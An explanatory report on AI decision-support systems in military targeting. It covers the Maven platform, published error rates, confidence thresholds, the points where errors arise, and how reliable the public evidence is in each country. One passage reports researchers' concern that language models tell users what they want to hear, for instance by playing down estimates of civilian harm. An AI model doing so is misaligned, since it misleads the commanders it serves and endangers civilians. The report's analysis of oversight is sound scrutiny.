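# Errors, speed and human oversight of AI decision support in military operations: the public evidence

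## What is an AI decision-support system, and where does it enter a strike decision?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and give information or recommendations to a human, who makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to plan maintenance, move supplies, run war games and help choose what to attack. Reports from the wars in Gaza and Ukraine made this last use a public controversy, and the war on Iran did so again in 2026.

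*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces computer support for military decisions back to the 1970s, when the programs ran on elaborate decision trees. These programs follow rules that somebody wrote down. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large collections of examples. Nobody wrote the rule that connects a certain patch of pixels to the label "missile launcher", and often nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. Explainability, the degree to which people can learn why a system gave a particular output, is therefore a much harder problem for the newer systems.

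Some AI decision-support systems only describe a situation, some predict what will happen next, and some recommend an action. Many do all three. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) also lists automating the steps that follow a decision as a defining function of these systems. In its example from the US Army, after a human approves a target, the software sends the target data and firing orders to the artillery units.

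### The line between support and autonomy

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The department's directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. The difference is who selects the target, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out. These definitions may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

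In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish the two kinds of system by how their mistakes lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a human believes the output and acts on it. They also concede that the distinction can blur. The American Patriot air-defence system can fall into either category, depending on its setting. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has picked out, while in automatic mode the system fires without the operator.

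People disagree about how much reassurance the indirect path offers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call it a flawed presumption that these systems preserve human judgment, because the software shapes the options before the human sees them. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but the indirect path still includes a person who can refuse, which is some safeguard. Its strength is an empirical question. This safeguard is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that forces attack nothing until a person approves it. The term doesn't specify how well that person has checked. It also isn't official American language. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 directive, noted that the term had never appeared in Defense Department policy.

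### Four kinds of component

A single product usually combines several kinds of program, which fail in different ways. This is why Wood and colleagues want people to stop using the word "AI" on its own in the debate.

Image recognition finds objects in pictures. Developers train a model on many labelled images of, say, tanks and aircraft, and the model then marks similar shapes in new satellite or drone footage. It tends to fail where the footage differs from the training images, because of snow, camouflage or a type of roof that was rare in training.

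Data fusion combines pieces of information that appear to concern the same thing. A satellite image, a radar track, an intercepted call and a social media post become one entry on a map. The typical mistake is a wrong match, such as assigning a phone to the house next door. Fusion can also hide how old the information is, since the same symbol may represent a report from this morning and one from three years ago.

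Scoring programs rank people or places by how closely they resemble known targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme that reportedly scored people in Pakistan on their phone records, travel and contacts in order to find couriers for terrorist groups. Journalists have reported Israeli systems that score people and evaluate buildings. A taxi driver, a doctor or a journalist may resemble a courier in their contacts and movements without being one.

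Language models, the technology behind chatbots, let an officer search many documents by asking a question in ordinary English and get a summary back. They can also translate text and draft orders. Wood and colleagues worry that software that transcribes and summarises intercepted speech may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious if it has had little training on local speech. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which in this setting could mean playing down an estimate of civilian harm. Their evidence comes from experiments with general-purpose models, and they present this as a plausible risk for military ones.

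Wood and colleagues observe that a program that only processes intelligence can make exactly the same mistake, of the same severity, as one that recommends targets. The danger is therefore not limited to scoring programs, although their output looks most like a list of people to kill and a recommendation comes closer to the strike.

### One building in the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle runs from finding a possible target, through checking, approval and attack, to assessing the result. Armed forces divide it up differently. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) has six phases, which begin with the commander's objectives and may overlap or run at the same time. This edition still gives an unusually detailed public account of who checks what, but it is probably out of date. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), relayed a Western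 press report that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine and foresaw a larger role for AI.

In a hypothetical case, an army suspects that its enemy assembles attack drones in a former furniture workshop, a long shed with a metal roof at the edge of a town.

The first step is detection, in which image-recognition software flags the shed because trucks and long crates seem to have appeared in the yard. An analyst should check the date of the satellite image and look at it to see whether the objects are really there.

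Identification is the harder step because it means working out what the building is for. Fusion software can link intercepted calls and older reports to the shed, and a scoring program can compare it with known drone workshops. People have to establish who uses the building now, and whether the sources are independent or all repeat one original report. American doctrine offers an extra check, called vetting, in which intelligence agencies examine targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may serve both civilian and military purposes. A former furniture workshop would be a reasonable candidate. But vetting is optional, and the agencies' findings don't bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring it for every target because that would overload the agencies.

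The next step is target nomination, an unapproved proposal to attack a person, object or place. American doctrine uses "nomination" both for the first suggestion that something might be a target and for the later request to strike a validated one. AI can rank the shed against hundreds of other candidates and attach the supporting evidence. Staff should check that striking the shed would serve the commander's objectives, and that its rank reflects the commander's priorities and not just how easily the software found it.

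Legal review and the estimate of civilian harm overlap with nomination. Under the American procedure, a board checks each candidate target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, with advice from military lawyers. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Software can search that list, map the homes around the shed and compare weapons by blast radius. People have to ask whether the list is complete and who will be nearby at the time of the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require trained and certified personnel to make the harm estimate, and don't allow a decision based on the casualty figure alone. Cases above a set level of expected harm go to the secretary of defense or the president.

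A commander then decides whether to approve the strike. AI can draft the briefing and the strike options, but the commander should weigh whether the evidence is good enough and recent enough for this attack. In the American air campaign process, though, the commander receives a prioritised list of targets to approve, reject or change, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the number of targets in a cycle at hundreds. The shed is one line on that list, and other people have already done most of the scrutiny it will get. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

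During the strike, software can track the target, update its position and transmit orders. The crew and their controllers can still call the attack off, and they should confirm that this is the right building, that it still matters, and that nothing has changed since approval, for instance that no bus has stopped outside.

The last step in the cycle is assessment. Image comparison can quickly show that the roof is gone, but people have to look for other evidence to find out whether there were drones under it and who died. If they don't, the database will record a destroyed drone workshop, and that record may later count as a confirmed example for the next search.

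The process above applies when there is time to plan. The shed is a deliberate target, one that staff choose and vet in advance. A dynamic target is one that forces find, or decide to attack, during operations. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against the common idea that deliberate targets are fixed and dynamic targets are mobile. The shed would become a dynamic target if it had missed the planned list and a commander wanted it hit this afternoon. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, dynamic targeting follows the same general standards of care, but the target may be described in less detail before the attack. Where one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, several of the steps above can be compressed into a much shorter approval.

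### Scores and thresholds

Suppose the software labels the shed "drone workshop" with a confidence score of 0.87. A confidence score is a number the system attaches to an output to indicate how likely that output is to be right. This score can be read as an 87 per cent probability only if somebody has tested the system under similar conditions and found that outputs with this score are right about 87 per cent of the time.

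A threshold is the score above which users treat an output as a detection or a nomination. The shed reaches an analyst's screen if the threshold is 0.8, but not if it is 0.9.

Two measures describe the effect of a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that the system flags. If the region contains 40 drone workshops (these numbers are invented too) and the software flags 20 buildings at a threshold of 0.9, of which 18 are workshops, precision is 90 per cent and recall is 45 per cent. At a threshold of 0.8, the same model flags 60 buildings, of which 36 are workshops. Recall doubles to 90 per cent, but precision falls to 60 per cent and the number of wrongly flagged buildings rises from 2 to 24.

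The base rate is the share of real targets in the population being searched. When real targets are rarer, a given detector produces more false alarms for each correct find, so a precision figure from a test where targets are common may not hold in a city where they are rare.

People can rely on a system's output too much or too little. Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice when it is right. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its actual accuracy in the situation warrants. This is hard for operators who never learn how earlier cases turned out.

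### Four places where an error can arise

The strike on the shed would have been a mistake if the building had always been a furniture workshop, or had become one again by the time it was hit. That mistake could have happened in four different ways.

The source data may be at fault. Perhaps drones did leave the building two years ago, but the unit then moved out, the carpenters came back, and nobody updated the file. In that case, every program may have worked as designed. The protection against this is data provenance, a record of where information came from, how old it is and who last checked it. An enemy can also corrupt data on purpose, for example by feeding false signals to a sensor.

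The error may lie in the model. The file was current, but the software mistook crates of table legs for crates of wings. Blanchard and Bruun stress that AI systems can fail in ways that users find very hard to predict or even notice, and that sometimes go unnoticed until serious harm has occurred.

The third place is the threshold. Commanders wanted more targets, so they lowered it from 0.9 to 0.8, which added 22 false alarms, including the shed that scored 0.87. Nothing malfunctioned; the commanders had accepted a certain rate of error, knowingly or not. Choosing the threshold is a command decision, even if it looks like a technical setting.

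The last possible point of failure is the human review. The analyst may have had evidence that the shed was not a valid target but approved the strike anyway, through haste or deference to the score. Or the system may have correctly warned that civilians were inside, and the analyst dismissed the warning.

In a real case these four will often combine, and only the human review can catch errors in the other three. Whether it does depends on what the reviewer can look at. Someone who checks the shed against the same outdated file that misled the software will find no discrepancy. More time would not help much, but a new photograph or a source outside the system might. The division also matters for reading published accuracy figures. A test that counts how often a model labels images correctly measures only the model, at one threshold, on the images in the test. It doesn't measure how old the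 files are, or how an analyst reviews sixty buildings at three in the morning.

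## Where has its use in war been documented, and by whom?

Most public evidence of AI decision support in war concerns the United States, and most of that concerns one system, Maven. There are useful but older accounts of Ukrainian software, and a large, disputed body of reporting on Israel. Evidence on Russia, NATO, Britain and China is thin.

Nearly everyone who supplies this evidence has an interest in how it sounds. Official statements are usually good evidence that a system exists, but officials choose what to disclose and tend to describe human control in reassuring terms. Reporters can go back to a named officer with questions, which encourages the officer to be careful, but that officer often helps to run the programme. An anonymous official may reveal what superiors want to hide, but readers can't judge the official's motives or how much the official saw. Companies want to sell their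 products. Budget and contract documents are less promotional, and they show what a government planned to buy and how much it may spend, but not whether anyone used the result in combat. Testing reports would be the best evidence of performance, if the test resembled war and the armed force didn't publish only the good results.

### Maven, from drone video to strike options

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven on 26 April 2017. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), limited the team's first task to helping analysts get through drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. The software was to detect objects, classify them and alert the analyst. American forces had far more video than their analysts could watch. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that drones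 in the Middle East had collected more than 4 million hours of it by 2019.

Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the Project Maven team, said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* that the team was starting with 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". That December, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the software had reached the forces fighting the Islamic State. Google worked on Maven but let the contract lapse after its employees protested in 2018.

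The name "Maven" now refers to two things, which makes many claims about it hard to interpret. Project Maven produced the image-recognition algorithms. The Maven Smart System, a platform made by the data-analysis company Palantir, shows officers the results alongside other intelligence. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe a display that combines satellite images, drone video, infrared sensors and location data. Yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue boxes mark places that forces must not strike.

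Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the first experiment with Maven, by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in August 2020, "did not go especially well", but that by 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting. They also cite a 2024 study of the corps by their own research centre and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, one of the few outside examinations of Maven. They quote its result on how many staff the work needed, but none on how often the output was right.

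Maven's use has grown rapidly since then. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helps run Maven, spoke of 20,000 active users in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports figures from the Pentagon official James Mazol of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The total includes users at the National Guard Bureau, so it doesn't show how many people work on targets. Harper also reports that the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025, and that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March 2026 that Maven become a formal program of record. These decisions are solid evidence of commitment, though the ceiling is only the most the Pentagon may spend.

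### The strikes of February 2024

On 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked Iranian forces and allied militias in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack in Jordan had killed three US service members. The aircraft hit more than 85 targets with more than 125 munitions, according to the *CENTCOM Statement on U.S. Strikes in Iraq and Syria* (2024) from U.S. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East.

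Later that month its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said in Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* that Maven's algorithms had helped to narrow down the targets, and to find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. Her forces had practised with the software for a year and began using it in real operations after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Bloomberg called this the strongest known confirmation that the US military was using such software to identify targets that it then hit.

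Moore said the software helped to find potential targets but not to verify them or to deploy weapons against them, and that a human checked every step that involved AI. She also said that in exercises in late 2023 an AI recommendation engine "frequently fell short" of humans at proposing the order of attack or the best weapon. This admission is probably the most believable part of the interview, since an official who promotes a system gains little by making it.

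Her account leaves open whether the software flagged each of the 85 targets, because it could have helped to narrow down the list without doing so. This ambiguity mattered when a civilian death came to light.

### Did AI play a part in the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi?

One of the strikes in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. His family told the story to Airwars, a watchdog that tracks civilian harm, which published it with The Independent. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) rightly presents the claim in its title as a question.

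The US military acknowledged al-Rawi's death in stages. In a December 2024 report, it accepted that the strikes had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, according to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, Newswav's repost of an article from The Independent. The military's report didn't specify whether they had died in Iraq or Syria, according to the Airwars casualty file. A letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025 named al-Rawi but didn't describe the strike. In July 2025 the Pentagon confirmed that it had killed one adult man and contacted his family. One source had listed al-Rawi among an armed brigade's "martyrs", but most sources, including people Airwars interviewed, said he belonged to no militant group.

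Central Command's spokesperson first told the journalists that after a comprehensive internal investigation there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

Airwars treats the second answer as an apparent contradiction of the first. Both could be true if the investigators searched files that don't record the software's contribution, but then "no indication" would be very weak evidence. Airwars gives some reason to suspect this, having reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found none so far that examined the technology used in choosing the target.

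The United States has therefore acknowledged that algorithms helped to find targets for the operation, and that the operation killed al-Rawi. It has not acknowledged that an algorithm flagged the car, and whether AI played any part in that strike is unknown. Even if an algorithm did flag the car, the cause of his death would remain unclear, because the software might have correctly identified a valid target and the people planning or carrying out the strike might have missed a civilian student standing beside it.

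Investigators would be able to answer the first of these questions if the target file noted which software had flagged the car, and when. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. That could help future investigators if the disclosure stays attached when staff copy the information into a target file.

### The war on Iran

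The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sift through data, and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he didn't identify any system. At a Pentagon briefing during the ceasefire that followed, Cooper again said that "humans are always in the loop in this process," according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

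Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave more detail in a talk reported by Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. He said that Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed how to attack and with which munitions. He said a commander could go from identifying a target to acting on it within one system, by clicking on a screen. Stanley was speaking at Palantir's conference about a product that his office helps to manage, so he had reason to present it favourably.

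If the account is right, Maven was proposing weapons in a major war by 2026. In 2024, Moore had said that the software only found candidates and that a recommendation engine was often worse than people at choosing weapons. In their remarks, neither Cooper nor Stanley explained what tests had justified the change or how often commanders rejected a proposal.

It is even harder to tell how the language models were used. Klare writes that Anthropic's Claude was added to Maven in late 2024, and that commanders can use the two together to list targets by type, rank them, and draw up new lists from damage reports. He doesn't attribute that description to a named official. Airwars cites reports that American forces also used Claude in their raid on Venezuela in January 2026. The Pentagon then clashed with Anthropic, which refused to support fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance,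 and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

In June the government credited a different model, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) quotes a declaration in which Stanley says Grok, working through Maven, "enabled" American forces to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The motion sought to dismiss a lawsuit that civil rights groups had brought against xAI over gas turbines that power its data centres.

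Stanley made the statement under oath, which gives it more weight than a conference speech. But "enabled" could cover anything from summarising reports to nominating targets. Terrill (2026) points out in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury in a Mississippi AI data center lawsuit* that Stanley didn't elaborate on how operators used Grok in combat. The government also needed to show that xAI's electricity supply mattered to national security, which gave it a reason to describe Grok's contribution generously. An AFP story on Space War, *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, attributes the same achievement to Maven as a whole.

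Stanley also stated in the declaration that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (small units of text) on the top-secret network each day, which he equated with up to 6 million pages. Language models are clearly used heavily inside Maven, but nobody has published how much of that text concerns targets.

Harper reports that by September, Stanley was crediting Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Official praise for the system mostly cites how many targets American forces hit. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, objects in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. The count also leaves out mistakes. The deadliest known mistake was the strike on a school in Minab, and when Klare wrote in May, it was still unclear whether AI had contributed to it.

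### Logistics, planning and translation

Officials describe many uses besides targeting, though often as plans. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), Stanley said his department was working to bring supply chains, budgets and force readiness into Maven. The war on Iran had exposed the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions in stock. Later that month, Harper quotes him as saying the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply data. Like Moore's remark about the recommendation engine, this admission deserves some trust because it goes against the speaker's interest.

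*Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) quotes a longer list of Grok's functions from Stanley's declaration: planning, writing reports, forecasting supply needs, managing personnel and supporting medical supply lines. The list doesn't include translation, an obvious job for a language model. It shows what the product offers, but is weaker evidence of how staff used it during the war.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest why logistics may lag behind. They designed two possible systems, one to resupply artillery with ammunition and one to plan air missions, and found that getting the necessary data would be harder than writing the software. Individual units keep much of that data in PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets that no central system can read.

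### Ukraine

Several of Ukraine's best-known systems do a simpler job than Maven. They send a target's position to somebody who can shoot at it. The fullest account, by Nadibaidze and colleagues, relies mostly on press reports that they couldn't verify. They stopped collecting evidence in September 2024, so the account is probably well out of date.

Kropyva began in 2014 as a project of the volunteer group Army SOS. A scout enters the coordinates of an enemy position in a tablet app, which passes them to the nearest artillery battery and does the ballistic calculations. According to a Ukrainian press report from 2022, 90 to 95 per cent of Ukraine's gunners used it. GIS Arta, also developed in Ukraine, gathers enemy locations from satellite, internet and radio sources and shares them in real time. Journalists have compared both systems to the ride-hailing service Uber.

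Ukraine's defence ministry created Delta with NATO partners, and the government formally adopted it in February 2023. It gives commanders a live map, which they combine with other intelligence to decide where and how to attack. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not establish how often commanders use it or with what results.

It is also uncertain how much of this is AI. Some experts call systems such as GIS Arta "traditional software", and a ballistic calculation needs only fixed rules. The case for calling Griselda AI is stronger. It processes information from satellites, drones, social networks and hacked databases, and Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, announced it as AI-based in 2023. But his ministry had set up the programme that supported its development, so the announcement was also partly promotional.

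Ukraine has also used foreign software. Palantir supplies a tool that combines commercial satellite images, heat sensors and drone footage, and its chief executive, Alexander Karp, has claimed that the company is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Fedorov confirmed only that Ukrainian forces used such systems to put together data on Russian troops, which informed their decisions. Ukraine has also used Palantir's products to help clear landmines and collect evidence of war crimes. Airwars says that the United States gave Ukraine a "basic" version of Maven to help identify Russian vehicles, people and buildings, with mixed results.

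### Israel, Russia, NATO, Britain and China

Israel's Gospel system reportedly recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Israeli military acknowledges both and calls them aids for its analysts. The most detailed account of how soldiers used them comes from anonymous intelligence sources who spoke to +972 Magazine.

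Much of the evidence on Russia comes from state media and a state manufacturer. In 2018 Russian media reported that the army would adopt Acacia-M, an automated system that sends commanders data on enemy positions, by the end of 2019. In 2023 the state corporation Rostec presented a version, Acacia-E, that it said could track 2,000 air targets at once. Nadibaidze and colleagues found it unclear whether the army intended to use that version, or was able to. They have somewhat better evidence for Bylina, a system that detects enemy radars and radios and works out how to jam them. Reports of Russian forces using Bylina in Ukraine, and losing it, have appeared since October 2023. But the claim that it contains AI comes from state-controlled media, and Russian officials have overstated the country's military AI before.

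NATO appears mainly in a supporting role. Besides the work on Delta, press accounts describe NATO advisers outside Ukraine using systems similar to those that Palantir supplies to Ukrainian commanders. British use in war is even harder to document. Stanley said at the event covered by Defense One that the Pentagon works with its closest intelligence partners, including Britain, and with "a few" NATO and Asian allies to understand their needs. His remark is evidence only of cooperation. On China, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention experiments with tactical and strategic systems in a single phrase. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so any evidence would have to come from exercises and purchases.

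### How good is the evidence for each country?

The table grades evidence that an army uses a system separately from evidence of what the system did in a given attack, because the first may reveal nothing about the second. Evidence is "strong" if named officials or official documents confirm the point, "fair" if it consists of detailed accounts that outsiders can't fully check, and "weak" if it consists of isolated or self-interested claims.

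| User | Use of such software in war | Its role in particular strikes | Main kinds of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong | Weak | Named officials, memoranda, contract figures, a sworn declaration |
| Ukraine | Strong for the software, fair for the AI in it | Weak | Ministers, press reports, company claims |
| Israel | Strong | Fair, but disputed | Official statements, anonymous intelligence sources |
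| Russia | Weak | None | State media, a state manufacturer, reports of lost equipment |
| NATO | Weak | None | Press reports |
| Britain | Weak | None | An American official's remark about cooperation |
| China | None | None | A passing mention of experiments |

These grades reflect how much each country discloses, which may differ greatly from how much its forces rely on AI. American officials have a particular reason to publicise their use of AI because they are seeking funding for it. At the conference where Mazol announced that Maven had passed 100,000 users, he also said the Pentagon was asking Congress to pay for new data centres.

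## How often are the systems wrong?

Armed forces rarely publish how often their targeting software is wrong. The few accuracy figures that have come out are nearly all American, and the two quoted most often date from 2021 and 2024. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are out of date, but they still show the conditions in which such systems fail and how easily a percentage can mislead.

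### The published figures

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites the best-known figures, which come from Pentagon data on Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The article, which Air Force Times also carried, gives these figures in the present tense, as if they described the software used against Iran, but nobody has shown that they do.

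*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from the online school DeepLearning.AI, adds that the 84 per cent figure came from analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps, and that Maven's training data was skewed towards desert settings. Neither retelling gives the number of images or the time the analysts had. It is also unclear whether the 60 per cent is recall, precision or some mixture. Recall of 60 per cent would mean that Maven missed four in ten real objects, while precision of 60 per cent would mean that four in ten of its labels were wrong, which is more dangerous for people living near the mislabelled objects.

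A 2026 book on Project Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes models whose success rate dropped from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. These figures come from *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book.

The other much-quoted figure comes from an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described it in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, from December 2021. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The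 90 per cent was the program's confidence in its own answers, not a measured success rate, though people often retell the story as one of a system that looked 90 per cent accurate and turned out to be 25 per cent accurate.

Livingstone describes the 25 per cent figure as a result from real conditions, but Simpson was describing a test in which the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed. Simpson's phrase "maybe about" also suggests that he was giving the figure from memory.

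The most recent public estimate comes from Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who told Livingstone in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is a remark in an interview, and it concerns drones at the front rather than a platform like Maven. But Matviyuk builds semi-autonomous drones and has little reason to play down what they can do. Manson gives a similar account of American drones. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says that automatic target recognition has not been successful on them, although algorithms adapted from Maven could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

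### Has anyone published a newer test?

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, written in 2026, reports that Maven's performance has "improved dramatically" since an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024. It gives no accuracy figures, old or new, and draws partly on industry sources and unpublished Palantir documents. The claim is still plausible, given the general progress in image recognition and the amount of data the programme has collected.

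The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently checks whether weapons and other military systems work in realistic conditions, but its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no chapter on Maven. Maven is also not on the public list of 173 systems that the office was overseeing on 30 September 2025. Other parts of the government have very probably tested Maven, but they don't seem to have released the results.

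The report gives some reason to want an independent test. DOT&E was able to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems that year, few of them built around AI. It rated 4 as effective, 4 as partially effective and 3 as not effective. The test plans it reviewed often covered too few of the conditions in which forces would use a system, including arctic and tropical environments. Maven's models had this problem in the Philippines. The office also wants more people with software and data analysis skills so that it can quantify the performance and risk of AI systems.

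According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. He said some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of good systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee its 173 programmes. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes each, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of forces receiving systems with undocumented shortcomings.

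The war on Iran has not produced a public error rate. Klare reports that the White House described all of the more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days as legitimate military targets, while The New York Times and other media reported visible destruction of civilian facilities. Because the White House acknowledged no errors among these strikes, its total can't be used to calculate an error rate. Critics who blame AI for the damage don't have a rate either, because outsiders don't know which targets the software proposed.

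### Why the models fail

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, calls an algorithm brittle when it can't adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. An image-recognition model learns whatever separates the labelled examples in its training data, which can include the background. If nearly every person in those images stands on pale, dusty ground, the model may partly be learning to find a dark shape on a pale surface, which would work poorly in a jungle. Mounting a sensor at a new angle can cause the same problem, because a missile seen from above has a different outline.

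The standard remedy is more data, but armed forces often can't get it. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* draws a contrast with self-driving cars, whose developers can film pedestrians and streetlights from every angle and in all weather, while pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get. Developers therefore use synthetic data, artificial images generated from real ones. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, a blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (Viveros Álvarez, 2024), objects that synthetic data often lacks accuracy because it only mimics real data. The objection is fair, but an imperfect picture of a launcher in snow may still be better than none, and only testing on real pictures can show whether it is.

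Retraining sometimes works. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American targeting cell helping the Ukrainians had software poorly adapted to snow and tanks. Manson tells Bateman that staff gathered more satellite footage and pressed technology companies to improve the algorithms overnight. They trained the algorithms on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and the software started to find things. A column of tanks on a road is probably an easy case. According to the review of Manson's book, the algorithms later had difficulty with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Manson also mentions algorithmic drift, the tendency of algorithms to become less accurate over time. This often happens to an unchanged model because the battlefield has changed, so even a good test result goes out of date.

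Enemies also change the scene on purpose. Camouflage mostly lowers recall, because the software misses real targets, and decoys lower precision, because it flags false ones. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting is effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged", and Livingstone suggests that Iran's fixed installations may fit that description better than the Ukrainian front does. Viveros Álvarez raises the possibility of adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model give the wrong answer, for instance by labelling civilian infrastructure as a military objective. Testing for ordinary deception requires realistic copies of enemy equipment, and DOT&E asks for more of these on its ranges, with the camouflage and decoys that enemy crews would use.

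Labelling errors can be hard to detect. A single algorithm may need perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to the review of Manson's book. A second person can check the label "tank" by looking at the image again, but the label "combatant" depends on what somebody does and for whom, which the labeller's data may not show. Viveros Álvarez warns that biased data could lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants, or to treat every ambulance as a target because fighters had once misused one. These examples are hypothetical, but a test would miss such errors if the people who labelled the test data made the same mistake as those who labelled the training data. The model's output would match the test labels, so the test would count its errors as correct.

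Even a model that works perfectly can give wrong results if its data is out of date, as with the furniture workshop whose file nobody had updated. A similarly outdated record reportedly led to the strike on the school in Minab.

Simpson was less worried by the 25 per cent than by the program's confidence. He said it was "confidently wrong" because the Air Force had trained it on the wrong data. This failure is common because the model calculates its confidence from the same learned patterns that produce the label. A high score means that the input resembles one category much more than the others the model knows, but the input may still be unlike the pictures the model learned from. The scores therefore tend to become unreliable in the same conditions as the labels.

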